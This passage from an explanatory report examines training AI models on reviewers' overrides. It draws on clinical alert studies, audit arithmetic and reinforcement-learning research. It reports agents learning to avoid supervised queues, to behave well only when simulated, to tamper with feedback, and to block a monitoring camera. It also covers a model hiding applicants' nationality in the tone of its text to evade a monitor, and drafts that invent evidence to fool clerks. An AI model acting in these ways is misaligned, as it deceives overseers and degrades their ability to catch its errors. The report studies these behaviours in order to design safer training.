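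Singh and colleagues, who propose training medical software on clinicians' overrides, sort overrides by cause and suggest a different response to each:

| Type of override | Why the clinician overrides | What the override should update |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Knows something about the patient that isn't in the record | The information the system uses |
| Judgment | Has the same information and disagrees | The reward |
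| Workflow | Agrees, but lacks the time, staff or tools | Nothing, so training should leave it out |
| Protocol | Has to follow a local rule | The system's knowledge of local rules |
| Capability | Lacks the skill or confidence to follow the advice | An estimate of the clinician's skill |

Ben's phone call to the plumber would lead to a context override. His mistake about hidden leaks is closest to a capability override, because it reveals more about Ben than about the draft.

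Clinicians don't label their overrides this way, so Singh and colleagues would infer the type from what the clinician did instead, their past overrides, how other clinicians responded to similar advice, and a short list of reasons on the screen. They want the list to take one or two clicks, because even ten seconds per recommendation would be too slow in a busy clinic. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ, 2024) has published its own taxonomy of override reasons, for software that advises patients as well as clinicians.

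### How inexperienced reviewers can remove good advice

Training on capability overrides is dangerous because it can make a system drop its best recommendations. In Singh and colleagues' main example, software recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that cuts hospitalizations for heart failure by about 26 percent. Of 50 primary-care doctors, 35 decline because they aren't sure they can manage the drug. A model trained on the majority's decision learns to rate the drug as a poor choice and stops recommending it, which Singh and colleagues call suppression bias.

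Their remedy is to give more weight to doctors who know the field. Leaving out the patient's condition and the payment contract, the probability that a doctor prefers an alternative $a'$ to the recommendation $r$ is

$$\sigma\big(\beta(\kappa)\,[R(a') - R(r)]\big), \qquad \beta(\kappa) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \kappa,$$

where $R$ is the true value of each action and $\kappa$ is the doctor's capability, from 0 to 1. A doctor with a high $\beta$ usually picks the better action, while a doctor with a $\beta$ near zero might as well toss a coin. Training also multiplies each doctor's record by $\beta$.

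Because $\beta$ enters twice, the result depends on its square. If the 15 able doctors accept the drug and the 35 inexperienced doctors decline it, the model learns to favor the drug only if $15\beta_{\text{able}}^2 > 35\beta_{\text{other}}^2$, so an able doctor's $\beta$ must be more than about 1.5 times an inexperienced doctor's. Suppose $\kappa$ is 0.9 for the able doctors and 0.2 for the others. If $\beta_1$ equals $\beta_0$, the ratio is 1.58 and the model keeps recommending the drug. If $\beta_1$ is half of $\beta_0$, the ratio is 1.32 and the model stops recommending it.

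The company also has to identify the most capable doctors. The method judges doctors by how well the current reward model predicts their choices. If that model has already learned to prefer a referral to a cardiologist, the 35 doctors who refer look competent and the 15 who prescribe look unreliable. Singh and colleagues recognize this circularity and propose checking the finished model against patient outcomes. They also warn that if the most capable doctors share a bad habit, giving them extra weight will amplify it.

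Suppression is hard to notice afterward. Once the software stops recommending the drug, nobody can override the recommendation, so the override rate looks excellent. Singh and colleagues suggest occasionally showing recommendations the model has learned to avoid and tracking what it no longer recommends.

The 50 doctors are hypothetical. Singh and colleagues work for Altitude, which builds such systems, and write that validation is still under way. But the classification is useful even without the mathematics, because an insurer could keep workflow overrides out of its training data by adding one button to the screen.

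### What hospital logs record

Hospitals have studied overrides for about two decades, mostly cases in which a doctor dismisses an automatic prescription warning. Their logs record real overrides, but the warnings usually follow fixed rules and don't learn from doctors' responses.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates between 46 and 96 percent. Expert reviewers judged from 29 to 100 percent of the overrides appropriate. The 29 percent figure comes from a study of kidney-related dose warnings, where doctors overrode 78 percent of them. A system that learned from that study's log to avoid overrides would mostly learn to withhold warnings that doctors should have followed.

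Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) measured the rates that were invented for the claims desk examples. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, they reviewed the medical records behind 382 warnings in the emergency department of a Seoul hospital. The warnings were wrong for the patient in 354 cases, so the error rate $e$ was 93 percent. Doctors overrode 340 of the wrong warnings, so $d$ was 96 percent, and 15 of the 28 correct ones, so $f$ was 54 percent. They rejected nearly all of the wrong warnings, but apparently out of a habit that also led them to reject many correct ones. These rates don't describe warnings in general, because Park and colleagues chose warnings that doctors often overrode.

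The hospital's own log listed 200 of the 382 warnings as overridden, but the medical records showed 355 overrides. Many doctors had removed a prescription when the warning appeared and then ordered the same drug again within 48 hours. Of the warnings logged as overridden, 7.0 percent were correct, compared with 7.7 percent of those logged as accepted, so the logged response was almost no help in telling whether a warning was correct. An insurer would have the same problem if clerks accepted a draft and then changed the decision in another program.

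Some overrides only postpone a decision. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined 1,243 alerts from a randomized trial. The alerts recommended treatment for high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode 59.6 percent of them, usually because they wanted to measure the patient's blood pressure again, review the chart or talk to the patient. The alert appeared as soon as they opened the chart, and one doctor complained, "Never met him yet. This field is too early."

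Yet doctors who saw the alerts placed the recommended kinds of orders more often than doctors who didn't (49.9 versus 34.6 percent). Blood pressure also fell more among patients whose doctors saw the alerts. Training on these overrides would have penalized advice that worked.

Override rates also depend on who receives the advice. Family and internal medicine staff overrode 52 percent of alerts about painkillers that may not suit a patient's genes, while emergency staff overrode 4 percent, according to *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*. If a company moved such software from family clinics to emergency rooms, the override rate might fall sharply without any improvement in the warnings.

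### The errors nobody looked for

Even an accurate record of overrides leaves out the errors that reviewers missed. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which a human decision determines whether anyone ever learns the right answer. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with bail, the main example in a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues. A court can see whether a released defendant misses the hearing, but not whether a jailed defendant would have. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) defines the recorded answer $Y$ as

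$$Y = \begin{cases} Y^\star & \text{if } D = 1, \\ \text{missing} & \text{if } D = 0, \end{cases}$$

where $Y^\star$ is the true answer and $D$ is the human decision. At the claims desk, $D$ is 1 if a clerk checks the draft properly. An override log is worse than the formula in one respect, because it contains an acceptance where $Y$ should be missing.

A model trained on such records has a narrower use than its developers intended. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that such a model estimates how likely an event is among people for whom somebody already expected it, not among people in general. Similarly, if an insurer used its log to build a detector of bad denials, the detector would learn to identify wrong drafts only among those that clerks already suspect.

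Comparing clerks can recover some of the missing information. Suppose the insurer assigns claims at random, and Ana overrides 12 percent of drafts while a colleague overrides 7 percent. Either the colleague misses errors or Ana objects to good drafts, and checking Ana's overrides would help show which. But *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* points out that standard statistical corrections for missing labels assume every case has some chance of getting a label. If no clerk ever reads the exclusion at the back of the contract, comparing clerks won't reveal errors that involve it.

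Reviewers may also know things the record leaves out, as judges do when they see a defendant in court. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that the data may then only narrow the answer to a range without further assumptions about the missing cases.

### Auditing accepted drafts

The most direct solution is to pick accepted drafts at random and have somebody check them thoroughly. In the second of the three invented rounds in the previous section, 7.6 percent of accepted drafts were wrong. If the insurer audits 400 of them, the usual 95 percent margin of error is

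$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.076 \times 0.924}{400}} \approx 0.026,$$

or about 2.6 percentage points. At ten minutes per draft, the audit would take 67 hours. Halving the margin would take four times as many audits.

An audit also gives an estimate of the detection rate, $d$. Clerks override 75 of the 1,000 drafts in that round and accept 925. Suppose a check of the overrides finds that 30 corrected real errors, and the audit implies about 70 errors among the accepted drafts. Clerks then caught 30 of about 100 errors, so $d$ is about 30 percent, or between about 24 and 39 percent given the audit's margin of error.

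With 400 audits per round, the insurer would probably notice that the share of wrong decisions among accepted drafts had risen from 4.5 percent in the first round to 9.5 percent in the third. It could easily miss the rise to 7.6 percent in the second round. A random sample also contains few claims of any rare kind. If only 20 of the 400 depend on the exclusion and half of those are wrong, the margin of error for that group is about 22 percentage points. The insurer should therefore audit a larger share of these claims and adjust the overall estimate to compensate.

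### Making hidden errors as costly as overrides

Audits can also change what training rewards. Under the plain penalty, an override costs the model 1 and an acceptance costs nothing, so the average cost of a wrong draft is only $d$. Suppose the insurer audits each accepted draft with probability $q$ and charges the model $1/q$ for every error the audit finds. The average cost of a wrong draft is now

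$$d \times 1 + (1-d) \times q \times \frac{1}{q} = d + (1-d) = 1.$$

Suppose clerks at an insurer review a model's drafts, and the model receives a penalty of 1 for each error they catch. If the insurer also audits a random tenth of the accepted drafts and gives a penalty of 10 for each error it finds, the expected penalty per error is 1 whether clerks catch 60 percent of errors or 10 percent. The model therefore gains nothing by hiding errors from the clerks.

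A correct draft still costs $f$ on average, because clerks override some of them. The insurer can fix this by auditing overrides too. It checks each one with probability $q'$ and refunds $1/q'$ if the original draft was right. The average cost of a correct draft is then

$$f \times 1 - f \times q' \times \frac{1}{q'} = 0.$$

With both audits in place, the model's average penalty per draft equals its error rate, so training no longer rewards it for agreeing with Ben. For the hidden leaks that Ben reviews, a correct payment now carries no penalty on average, even though he overrides 80 percent of payments, while a denial carries a penalty of 1, even though he accepts 90 percent of denials.

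This is arithmetic, not an experimental result, and it assumes that auditors are always right. If they find an error with probability $a$, the expected penalty for a wrong draft is $d + (1-d)a$. When $a$ is 80 percent, that penalty is 0.92 if clerks catch 60 percent of errors and 0.82 if they catch 10 percent. Hiding errors again lowers the penalty, though by much less than it did without audits. The insurer could set the audit penalty at $1/(qa)$ instead, but only if it knew $a$ and auditors were equally good at finding every kind of error.

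Real auditors vary a lot in how closely they agree with each other. Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 for the level expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The studies reviewed by Poly and colleagues report values from 0.79 to 0.97. Park and colleagues' reviewers, a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse, reached only 0.47 on whether a warning was right and 0.28 on whether the doctor had responded properly. They settled their disagreements by discussion, which an insurer would have to pay for too.

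Rare audits also make the penalty erratic. Suppose a batch of drafts contains 40 hidden errors. If the insurer audits 1 percent of accepted drafts, it has a 67 percent chance of finding none of them, and the penalty for each one it finds is 100. If it audits 10 percent, the chance of finding none is 1.5 percent and the penalty is 10. The average penalty per hidden error is the same, but the model would need far more data to learn from the rarer audits. Developers also often cap extreme rewards to keep training stable. With a cap of 10, the average penalty for a hidden error under the 1 percent audit would be only 0.1, so the model would gain by hiding errors.

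Audits fail in a more worrying way when the same persuasive letter misleads both clerks and auditors. Suppose that in plainly written drafts, clerks catch 60 percent of errors and auditors catch 90 percent of the rest. With a penalty of 1 for each caught error, the expected penalty for a wrong draft is 0.96. If citing an invented engineer's assessment halves both catch rates, the expected penalty falls to about 0.62, so training favors inventing engineers. Auditors should therefore decide each claim from the claim file before reading the letter.

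### Reviewing without the draft

In a blind second review, another clerk decides the claim without seeing the draft or the first clerk's decision. This takes as long as handling the claim from scratch, so an insurer could do it only for a sample. Under the European Central Bank's guide to banks' internal models (ECB, 2026), a bank that rates borrowers mainly by human judgment should similarly have different analysts independently re-rate a representative sample.

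Two independent reviews also allow an estimate of the errors that both reviewers missed, with a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose each reviewer finds 60 errors, and 36 of these appear on both lists. The second reviewer then found 60 percent of the first reviewer's errors. If that rate holds for all errors, the total is $60 / 0.6 = 100$. Together the reviewers found 84 different errors, so they missed about 16.

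This estimate is too low when reviewers share a blind spot. Suppose both catch 90 percent of the errors about amounts, which make up two-thirds of the 100, but never read the exclusion at the back of the contract. They again find 60 errors each, but now have 54 in common, so the estimated total is $60 \times 60 / 54 \approx 67$, which leaves out every error about the exclusion.

The insurer could instead ask the reviewing clerk to record a decision before seeing the draft. Comparing that decision with the clerk's final one shows how often the draft changed the clerk's mind, and an audit can show whether the changes were improvements. *What is Human in Judgment?* used this order to measure automation bias. The extra step uses up most of the time the assistant was supposed to save, which would be tolerable on a random 5 percent of claims but not on all of them.

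### Planting errors

An insurer can measure detection directly by planting errors and counting how many its clerks catch. Airports already do this with threat image projection, which inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags. The airport knows how many threats it inserted, and security officers get regular feedback on whether they found them.

Officers at one European airport caught 88 percent of the planted threats, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). At many airports, EU rules require officers who fall below a minimum detection rate to retrain and pass a test before they return to screening. The 88 percent figure doesn't show that planting threats improves detection.

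*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people caught a smaller share of targets when 2 percent of images contained one than when 50 percent did. They also raised fewer false alarms and decided faster that an image was clear. If clerks react the same way, both $d$ and $f$ will fall as the assistant improves, and a larger share of its remaining errors will get through. Planted errors would keep mistakes from becoming so rare that clerks stop expecting them.

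The planted errors have to look real. When 51 airport officers rated 600 projected images, they found 34 percent unrealistic in some way. The share was 8 percent for bags and 65 percent for loose items in trays. Officers interviewed beforehand mentioned threats placed where no terrorist would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse.

An insurer that planted obvious errors would overestimate how well its clerks catch mistakes. Real errors found in its audits would work better because someone has already missed them. With 100 planted errors, the insurer could estimate the detection rate for that kind of error to within about 10 percentage points. It would also have to remove each planted draft before the letter was sent, and keep the clerks' responses to these drafts from counting for or against the model in training.

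### Waiting for the outcome

Later events can show whether a decision was right, with little extra effort. Singh and colleagues would check their reward model against hospital admissions and test results over the following 30 to 90 days. Training can use these outcomes too, but they have limits even as a check. A patient who ends up in the hospital after a referral might have ended up there anyway, so Singh and colleagues insist on statistical methods that separate the effect of a decision from the patient's condition. They also note that outcome data go missing when patients switch insurers or get care elsewhere.

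*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) raises the more basic objection that a good outcome is not the same as a good decision. A clerk may rightly deny a claim on the evidence in the file, and months later a neighbor may produce a photograph of the burst pipe. Penalizing a model for this denial would train it on bad luck. Over thousands of claims, luck should roughly cancel out, so outcomes are better for comparing two versions of the assistant than for judging a single draft.

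Sometimes the outcome can never be observed. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies neurological patients whose treatment decisions make it impossible to know whether they would have recovered. It scores a model on known outcomes where they exist and on experts' guesses for the other patients, and keeps the two groups separate. An insurer could do the same with claims that nobody appeals, as long as it didn't treat the guesses as known outcomes.

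### What reviewers gain from overriding

Corrections are informative only if reviewers object when they see a mistake and stay silent when they don't. Reviewers may not do this if one response takes even slightly more effort than another. In the blood pressure trial, doctors had to give a reason to override an alert, but could defer it until the next visit without giving a reason. They deferred 14.6 percent of alerts, and in a tenth of those cases they deferred again at a later visit. Samal and colleagues suspect that some doctors were short of time and others were avoiding the question.

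Overrides can also reflect financial incentives. Singh and colleagues point out that when American clinics earn a fee for every service, referring a heart patient to a cardiologist creates more billable visits. A doctor who refers the patient instead of prescribing the drug is then making a sensible business decision. A model trained on such overrides would learn to recommend the more profitable option.

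Reviewers might also override drafts to influence the next version of the model. Suppose five clerks think a certain kind of damage deserves $1,000, $1,100, $1,200, $1,300 and $1,900, and the model learns the average of their corrections, $1,300. If the most generous clerk changes every draft to $4,900, the average rises to $1,900, the amount that clerk thinks is right.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that two recent RLHF methods for combining different people's preferences are open to this sort of manipulation. With one of them, a single strategic person can make the resulting policy almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. In the paper's example, a person who disagrees with everyone else gains much more influence over the result by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

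A training method is strategyproof if nobody can do better by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that with $k$ people, any strategyproof method can in the worst case deliver as little as $1/k$ of the average benefit of the best policy, which is a fifth for five clerks. They prove this by treating training as an election and applying a classic theorem that a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.

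One proposed compromise is to use the median. In the example, the median stays at $1,200 however high the most generous clerk goes. The proposed algorithm estimates each person's preferences separately, takes the median for each feature of the output, and allows for errors in the estimates by planning for the worst plausible case. A person can still gain by lying, but the possible gain shrinks as each person supplies more comparisons.

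The theory requires everyone's data to cover the full range of possible behavior. An override log is unlikely to do so, because clerks see only what the current model drafts. The theory also assumes that people compare a fixed set of examples, but clerks choose which drafts to change.

Using the median also brings back suppression bias, since most of the 50 doctors declined the drug. Weighting doctors by capability would protect the recommendation, but it would also give a highly rated doctor more power to steer the model. Many clerks probably don't know or care how their corrections affect the next version, so for an ordinary insurer, suppression seems more likely than steering.

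### What bank supervisors expect

Bank supervisors have long treated overrides as evidence about a model. In its guidance, a US bank regulator told banks to evaluate the reasons for overrides and track how the overridden decisions turned out (OCC, 2011). It said that a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved results, often meant the model needed revision.

US supervisors have since dropped that advice. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other regulators in April, replaced the 2011 guidance and does not mention overrides. It still encourages banks to listen to the people who use a model and to compare its outputs with real outcomes. It excludes generative and agentic AI as too new, and supervisors will not criticize a bank just for failing to follow it.

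The ECB's guide, updated in June 2026, is much more specific about the models that banks use to calculate how much capital they need. Banks must document each override, including the reasons for it, and analyze how the affected loans perform. The ECB finds it particularly useful to compare a model's accuracy before and after overrides. It also wants banks to look for recurring causes that might justify changing the model. Where a model learns from human judgments, banks should regularly check that different people don't label cases in systematically different ways. That check would reveal the disagreement between Ana and Ben if it came before the assistant learned to agree with each of them.

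The ECB also expects banks to set a maximum share of overrides, and to tighten their rules if overrides don't consistently make the model more accurate. Such limits are reasonable for loan officers, who might be too generous to their own customers. They would be harmful at a claims desk that trains a model on its log, because clerks who had reached the limit would have to accept drafts they knew were wrong, and training would count those drafts as successes.

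The before-and-after comparison would work better for an insurer, although an insurer would have to rely on audits, whereas a bank can eventually see whether borrowers repay or default. In the second invented round, clerks override 75 of 1,000 drafts, 45 of which were already correct. If the clerks replace those 45 with wrong decisions and correct the other 30, the overrides raise the number of wrong decisions from 100 to 115. An insurer that found this would have good reason to train its clerks before training its model on their corrections.

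## Training methods that weaken the incentive

A model trained on an accurate log of overrides can still learn to avoid people, depending on the training algorithm. Some algorithms train an agent to avoid situations where a person might intervene, while others train it as if no one ever will. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) identifies which algorithms have each effect.

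In a modified-action Markov decision process, the reward comes from the task, and an override only changes which action the agent carries out. The process adds one function to the usual description of a task. This function, $\mathcal{P}_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, is the probability that the agent carries out action $a$ in situation $s$ when its policy is $\pi$. It equals the policy's own probability of choosing $a$ unless there is a supervisor, in which case it also depends on what the supervisor allows.

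Suppose the insurer's assistant earns a reward of 1 for every claim it closes. In one queue, a clerk watches and stops half of the assistant's attempts, which then earn nothing, so the average attempt earns 0.5. Nobody watches the other queue, but some of its claims lack documents, so the average attempt there earns 0.8. An algorithm that directly maximizes reward therefore learns to pick the unwatched queue.

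Q-learning reaches a different answer. It estimates the value of each action from

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big],$$

where $R$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next situation and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. Each estimate concerns the action the agent actually carried out. When the clerk stops the assistant, the algorithm learns that stopping earns nothing, and its estimate for closing a claim stays at 1. The maximum also assumes that the agent will be free to take the best action next time. Q-learning therefore values the watched queue at about 1 and prefers it, provided the clerk lets some attempts through.

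Sarsa, a related algorithm, replaces the maximum with the value of a single next action. "Empirical" Sarsa uses the action that was actually taken, including any override, so it assigns the watched queue a value of 0.5 and the agent learns to avoid that queue. "Virtual" Sarsa draws the next action from the agent's own policy, whether or not the supervisor would allow it, and gives the same result as Q-learning.

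Langlois and Everitt tested these predictions on a small task with a practice version and a real version. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earned 1 in the practice version and 3 in the real one, while doing the task properly earned 0 and 2. Before each real attempt, a supervisor simulated what the agent would do in the practice version. If the agent would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real attempt and the agent received a penalty of 3. The agent chose a version but ended up in the other one 10 percent of the time. The last column of the table gives the average reward calculated from these rules.

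| Algorithm | Version chosen | In practice | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Practice | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Behaves | Exploits | 2.7 |

Evolution strategies maximize reward directly, by trying many slightly different policies and favoring the ones that earn the most. They produced an agent that behaved well in the simulation and exploited the flaw outside it. Empirical Sarsa learned to stay where nobody checked. Q-learning earned the least reward, but Langlois and Everitt consider it arguably the best choice, because its constant failed attempts to exploit the flaw make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

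Training an agent to disregard overrides can also stop it from avoiding things that impair it. In another test, the agent could drink whisky that made its later moves random. Agents trained with Q-learning and virtual Sarsa did not disable an off switch, but they drank the whisky because they treated the random moves like any other override. Agents trained with the other two algorithms avoided the whisky but disabled the switch.

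In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong defined safe interruptibility. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite interruptions, it learns a policy that would be optimal if nobody ever interrupted it again (*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2017). Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning already has this property and that Sarsa can easily be changed to have it. The guarantee holds only in the long run and only if the agent keeps trying every action, which it can't do if a supervisor always blocks the same one.

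### Why this protection does not cover override penalties

In these results, overrides do not affect the reward. If the insurer subtracts 1 from the assistant's reward for each override, that penalty becomes part of $R(s,a)$, and Q-learning will learn to avoid it like any other loss. The theorem still holds, but avoiding overrides is now part of the task. Methods such as RIFT then need information about the real task from another source.

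Current language-model training mostly resembles the unprotected case, for two reasons. First, when a company such as Cursor trains on accepts and rejects, the rejection itself is the penalty. Second, the usual algorithms are policy-gradient methods, which raise the probability of whole outputs that scored well. Examples are PPO, which *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes as common in RLHF, and GRPO. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) lists policy gradients among the methods that are not safely interruptible, though a simple modification can sometimes fix this.

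Even a coding agent rewarded only for passing tests could learn to avoid interruptions, much as Pronovost and colleagues' simulated robot avoided stops that ended its task. Langlois and Everitt tested tiny tasks with a handful of situations, so their results are evidence of the incentive's direction but very little evidence of its strength in a large model.

### Feedback on an action the agent did not take

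An agent can also get good feedback by interfering with the feedback process. Suppose that when the assistant floods clerks with long messages, they approve everything for the rest of the afternoon. Ordinary training would reinforce the flooding because approval followed it.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, break this link by drawing two actions from the policy at each step. The agent carries out one of them, $a$, and the reviewer gives feedback on the other, $k$. Training then changes only the probability of $k$:

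$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \tilde d\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, $\alpha$ for the step size and $\tilde d$ for the feedback the agent receives.

Suppose reviewers would honestly score useful work at 1 and flooding the clerks with messages at 0, but every score rises by 10 after a flood. With ordinary feedback, work earns 1 and flooding earns 10. With decoupled feedback, the agent is equally likely to flood the clerks whichever action the reviewer is scoring. If it floods them a fifth of the time, both scores rise by an average of 2, to 3 for work and 2 for flooding, so work keeps its lead of 1.

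Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. The simulation stored the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push. They counted an episode as tampering if the stored feedback differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average return on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
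| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback the agent could not touch | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from the approval methods themselves, before decoupling was added. These methods score each action by its expected long-term value and give the agent no credit for later scores, so the agent has no reason to seek out chances to tamper. It still pushed the blocks when it came across them, and decoupling removed much of this remaining tampering. The figures average only two training runs, and the approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the simulated reviewer knew the task very well.

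The proof assumes that tampering shifts the feedback on every action equally. A persuasive letter violates this assumption because it raises only its own score. If the assistant asks for feedback on a denial that cites an imaginary engineer, the clerk may approve it whether or not the assistant sends it. The method therefore does nothing about hidden errors or agreement with Ben.

An override log also lacks the necessary data, since clerks judge only the drafts the assistant gives them. However, having a clerk review a draft before the letter goes out already provides some of the benefit. Uesato and colleagues point out that an action's effects can't corrupt feedback given before the action. Office software that acts first and lets people undo the action later loses this advantage.

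### Limiting credit for later steps

An agent that works in several steps can influence a later review through its earlier steps. For example, the assistant might summarize the claim file, then draft a decision that the clerk checks against the summary. If training rewards the summary when the clerk accepts the decision, it will favor summaries that leave out the plumber's invoice.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose giving each step credit only for its own score. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses a step to maximize its reward plus all the rewards expected afterwards. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) maximizes

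$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be later on. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only because the overseer approves of each step toward them. The overseer has to predict a step's value without seeing how things turned out.

Researchers at Google DeepMind tested MONA on two tasks with a small Gemini model and on a simple grid world. In one task, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, which its bad programs passed. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but wrote programs that did better on separate, good tests. In the grid world, an agent had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. An agent trained with a long planning horizon learned to block the camera with one box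 and score twice. The MONA agent pushed in one box as intended.

The loan task most resembles the work of a claims desk. The model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan from the rewritten text alone. In the made-up data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality.

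Ordinary training produced a model that almost never triggered the monitor but scored higher than it could have without using nationality. It hid the applicant's nationality in the tone of its rewritten text. For a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, the text described a very low debt-to-income ratio. For an otherwise identical English applicant, it warned that the same figures left very little disposable income. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the model's performance dropped sharply. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and the swap did not affect its performance.

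This experiment is good evidence that passing credit back from a final decision can teach a model to slant the material leading up to it. An override log records that final decision. An insurer that used each override to penalize every earlier step would recreate the experiment's ordinary training.

MONA doesn't help when a single step is enough to fool the reviewer, and Farquhar and colleagues give sycophancy as an example. A denial written to suit Ben can fool a reviewer in one step, and so can a summary that omits the invoice, if the person scoring it hasn't opened the file. MONA may also reduce performance, because the agent can't learn good plans that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, which they considered weak enough to monitor and correct, though agents have since become much more capable.

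The approval also has to stay independent of outcomes. In one variation, the researchers scored each summary by letting a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and checking the result. The model soon learned to hide nationality in the tone again, where the fixed copy could detect it.

### Feedback after the consequences

Liang and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite, which is to show reviewers the consequences before asking what they think. A reviewer who judges advice on the spot has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice can distort that prediction. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), has four steps:

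1. A user talks to the assistant and makes a decision.
2. A separate simulation works out what happens next.
3. The evaluator sees the outcome and compares the assistant's service with an alternative.
4. Training with PPO or DPO makes the preferred service more likely.

The simulation must not depend on what the assistant told the user. Otherwise the assistant could improve its ratings by making the simulated future look better.

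The main test used a simulated shop in which only the assistant could see the products' features, similar to the one in the group's later paper *Machine Bullshit*. Llama-3.1-70B played the customers and provided the feedback, and the training set had 10,000 comparisons. Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with the help of models trained on either immediate or hindsight feedback. Buying a product without the required feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. Buying a suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable one.

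| Measure | Immediate feedback (RLHF) | Hindsight feedback (RLHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before seeing the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after seeing the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The top row shows what an ordinary override log would record. By that measure, the model that led people into bad purchases looks slightly better, although the difference is far smaller than the spread between participants. An insurer that compared the two models by their override rates could easily keep the worse one.

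This is the only experiment among these training methods that measured the result on people, but the training feedback came from another language model. The shop's simulation also had accurate information about every product. An insurer's simulation would have to predict whether a household would win an appeal, and if it left out the exception for hidden leaks, it would confirm Ben's mistake.

Reviewers also learn the outcomes of some decisions but not others. In the experiment, people who bought nothing received no further information, so they couldn't find out that they had turned down a good product. Similarly, a reviewer may never learn that a denial was wrong if nobody appeals it.

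Farquhar and colleagues criticize hindsight feedback directly because scoring steps by their outcomes brought back the hidden nationality in their loan task. Hindsight feedback suits a single decision whose harm appears later, such as a bad recommendation to a shopper, while MONA suits an agent whose early steps can influence how somebody evaluates the later ones. For a claims assistant that only drafts letters, hindsight feedback from appeals and audits seems more useful. The case for MONA would be much stronger if the assistant also gathered the evidence and wrote the summary that clerks rely on.

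### Helping the reviewer

All these methods still need someone to recognize good work. A critic model can help by pointing out mistakes to the reviewer. If it raises the detection rate, the assistant gains less from hiding errors, even under a plain override penalty.

Models can be weak critics without special training. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) generated nearly 10,000 reviews of research papers with two models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large, and planted 145 errors. The models found only a small fraction of the errors and gave higher scores than human reviewers did. Adding one sentence telling them to verify the content roughly doubled detection, while giving them the papers' figures made it worse. Both models are well behind the best ones now available, which probably find more errors. Still, the effect of that one sentence suggests that a model asked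 for a review may not be checking the content.

Training can help a model recognize its own errors. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) trained a single model to solve problems and criticize its own reasoning as it went. After learning only from examples, the model judged 4 percent of its answers wrong, although 29 percent were. After reinforcement learning with a reward for its critiques, it judged 21 percent wrong. Even if all of those judgments were correct, it would still have missed more than a quarter of the errors. Using its critiques of individual steps as a reward for solving the problems brought no reliable gain.

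A critic can also lower the detection rate if people rely on it. Suppose clerks catch 60 percent of errors alone. The insurer adds a critic that flags half of the errors. Clerks catch 90 percent of the flagged errors, but they relax on the unflagged drafts and catch only 20 percent of the errors there. They now catch

$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 55\%$$

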